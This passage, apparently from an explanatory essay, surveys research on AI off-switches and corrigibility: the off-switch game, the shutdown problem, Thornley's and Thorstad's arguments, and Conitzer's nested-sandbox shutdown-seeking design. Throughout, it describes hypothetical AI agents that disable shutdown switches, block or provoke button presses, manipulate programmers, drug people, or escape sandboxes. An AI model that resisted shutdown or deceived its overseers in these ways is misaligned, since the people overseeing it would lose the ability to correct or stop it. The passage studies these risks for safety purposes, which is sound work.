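| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better, and equal only if the human never errs |

A robot that is certain its action is good will therefore defer only to a perfect human. But the calculation uses the robot's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates a 99% chance that its action is good when the true figure is 80%, and the human errs 10% of the time. By its own estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9, so it bypasses the switch. In fact, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8. The robot's overconfidence keeps anyone from using the off-switch in the case where it would help most.

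Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so making it doubt everything is not a good answer. Additional doubt makes the robot more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Sometimes a robot also ought to bypass the person. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch.

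The model leaves out other ways the robot could learn what the human values. If it had one, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself whether to act. The model also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, and designers may fail to give it that goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. It would have reason to study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist being turned off once it had started drugging people.

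### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
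5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The first requirement is easy to meet for simple programs but becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button or persuading its programmers not to press it.

One solution is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose the agent scores 10 if it finishes its work and *c* if it shuts down when someone presses the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. The agent could cut that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change would lower its score for finishing the work from 10 to 9.

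| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Makes a press less likely | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Makes a press more likely | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

The agent scores best by preventing the press if *c* is below 7.75 and by causing it if *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues warn that, in the second case, the agent might deliberately do something harmful to get its programmers to press the button. The safe range between these values narrows as the agent loses fewer points by interfering with the button. If it loses none, only *c* = 10 is safe.

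Soares and colleagues suggest giving the agent the same reward when the shutdown button is pressed as it could have received if the button had not been pressed, which makes it indifferent to the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working or to repair it after an accident. In 2015, they knew of no solution that met all five requirements.

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem keeps the requirements about the button and about pursuing normal goals competently, but drops the one about building other agents. It also assumes a perfect switch, which always works, is always within people's control and always stops the agent. The problem is then to design an agent that leaves the switch that way. Thornley proves three theorems, which roughly say:

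- Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- A patient agent will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the higher the costs it will accept.

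Patience helps an agent complete long tasks, but it can also make the agent harder to stop. Thornley suggests examining each condition in the theorems and training agents to violate one of them. A quick check found no condition that an agent could clearly violate while remaining useful and safe to stop.

Thorstad replies that these theorems describe an agent before anyone has asked it to stop, and that the request changes the situation. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm.

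Suppose a robot in the off-switch game estimates an 80% chance that its action is good, and a human who errs 10% of the time tells it to stop. Its estimate should fall to about 31%. Acting against the request would then have an average value of about −10.8, so the robot should stop even if it could disable the switch. If it had started at 99%, its estimate would fall only to about 92%, acting would still be worth 7.5, and it would ignore the request. Thorstad's argument therefore works for an agent that cares about people's interests and is not too confident that its action is good, but an off-switch also has to work when one of those assumptions is false.

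Thorstad also objects that proposed solutions make agents less useful. One approach, by Cullen and colleagues, trains agents to have no preference between short and long periods of operation, which removes a reason to resist shutdown. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, but it can press a button to gain three more. An agent trained this way chooses the longer game only about half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers. This loss of usefulness may be acceptable in a system that can do serious harm, but probably not in a program that sorts email.

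Soares and colleagues argue that a shutdown switch the system cannot reach is not enough. They think it unwise to build a system that has a reason to resist shutdown and merely lacks the means, because a more capable system may find a way that its designers missed. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element that fights the heating coil. This is a good argument against relying on an independent switch alone, but the switch is still worth having because the attempt to remove the system's reason to resist may also fail.

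### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, reverses the problem by making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its secondary one. An AI system that cannot shut itself down does the work, because that is the best it can achieve. One capable enough to shut itself down does so before anything else. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, had already proposed a version in which the shutdown also serves as a warning that the system has developed a dangerous ability.

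Conitzer's arrangement puts one sandbox, or closed computing environment, inside another. The AI system works in the inner sandbox, and a simple shutdown button sits just outside it. Designers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system out. If they worry that the system might gain free access to the web, for example, they can create a page that opens the inner sandbox when the system visits it. They tell the system about the page, so visiting it becomes the quickest way to reach its goal.

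A system that aims to shut down could still do damage on the way. It might manipulate people into switching it off, a risk that Soares and colleagues had already pointed out and that Goldstein and Robinson think is manageable. It might create other AI systems to make sure that the shutdown lasts. Conitzer discusses five further concerns:

- People may not keep to the plan. After a shutdown, a developer might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, which defeats the purpose of the warning.
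- New goals may emerge. A capable system might begin to value its own survival, or delay its shutdown to help other AI systems shut down.
- The system may not pursue the goal as stated. If its earlier training tells it to complete every task, it might put off the shutdown until it has finished the second goal.
- People may become dependent. A system could run essential services for years and then find a way to shut itself down. Conitzer suggests exits that a system can use either immediately or never.
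- The system may waste effort on escape attempts instead of working. Conitzer considers this solvable, because a system that decides well would soon give up and return to its task.

Conitzer also sketches a proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI under strong assumptions. Designers must anticipate every dangerous ability, abilities must not jump past the point at which the inner sandbox opens, the system must press the button as soon as it can, and people must then stop building more capable systems.

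Like LightSail's reboot command, this safety valve depends on the system that may be at fault. It would be a sensible addition to an independent switch but a poor replacement for one.

### What an independent switch leaves to people

In industry, an emergency stop is separate from the process it halts. Lee and colleagues, who tested stop signals on web pages, point out that a signal may never reach the agent, or the agent may read it and carry on. A switch in separate hardware removes the second failure because it does not need the system's cooperation. In Thornley's terms, it supplies a button that always stops the equipment it controls. Separate hardware does not ensure that anyone presses the button in time or that the stop reaches everything. Chip locks and legal stop requirements have the same limits when nobody has noticed the harm.

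*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives three conditions for a simple off-switch: the problem must be detected in time, the parts must be within reach, and stopping the system must not create a greater hazard. These conditions are easiest to meet when a system has clear boundaries and its operators have tested the shutdown procedure. They are harder to meet when a problem develops slowly, several components contribute to it, or essential services depend on the system.

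These conditions limit how much a better switch can achieve. Suppose people notice a harmful system in time in 60% of cases, decide to stop it in 90% of those, and can reach every part of it in 80% of the cases where they decide to. A switch that works 95% of the time would then end the harm in about 41% of all cases, and one that works 99.99% of the time would end it in about 43%. With the better switch, raising the chance of noticing from 60% to 80% would bring the figure to about 58%.

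Preparation can improve the other steps. Before an emergency, an organisation can decide what it would stop, who can order the shutdown, how connected systems will respond and which services must continue by other means. Spacecraft teams can rehearse such a plan for one vehicle with a known list of commands. The operator of a widely used AI system may also need other companies to act, and if they have not agreed in advance, they will have to discuss it while the system is still running.
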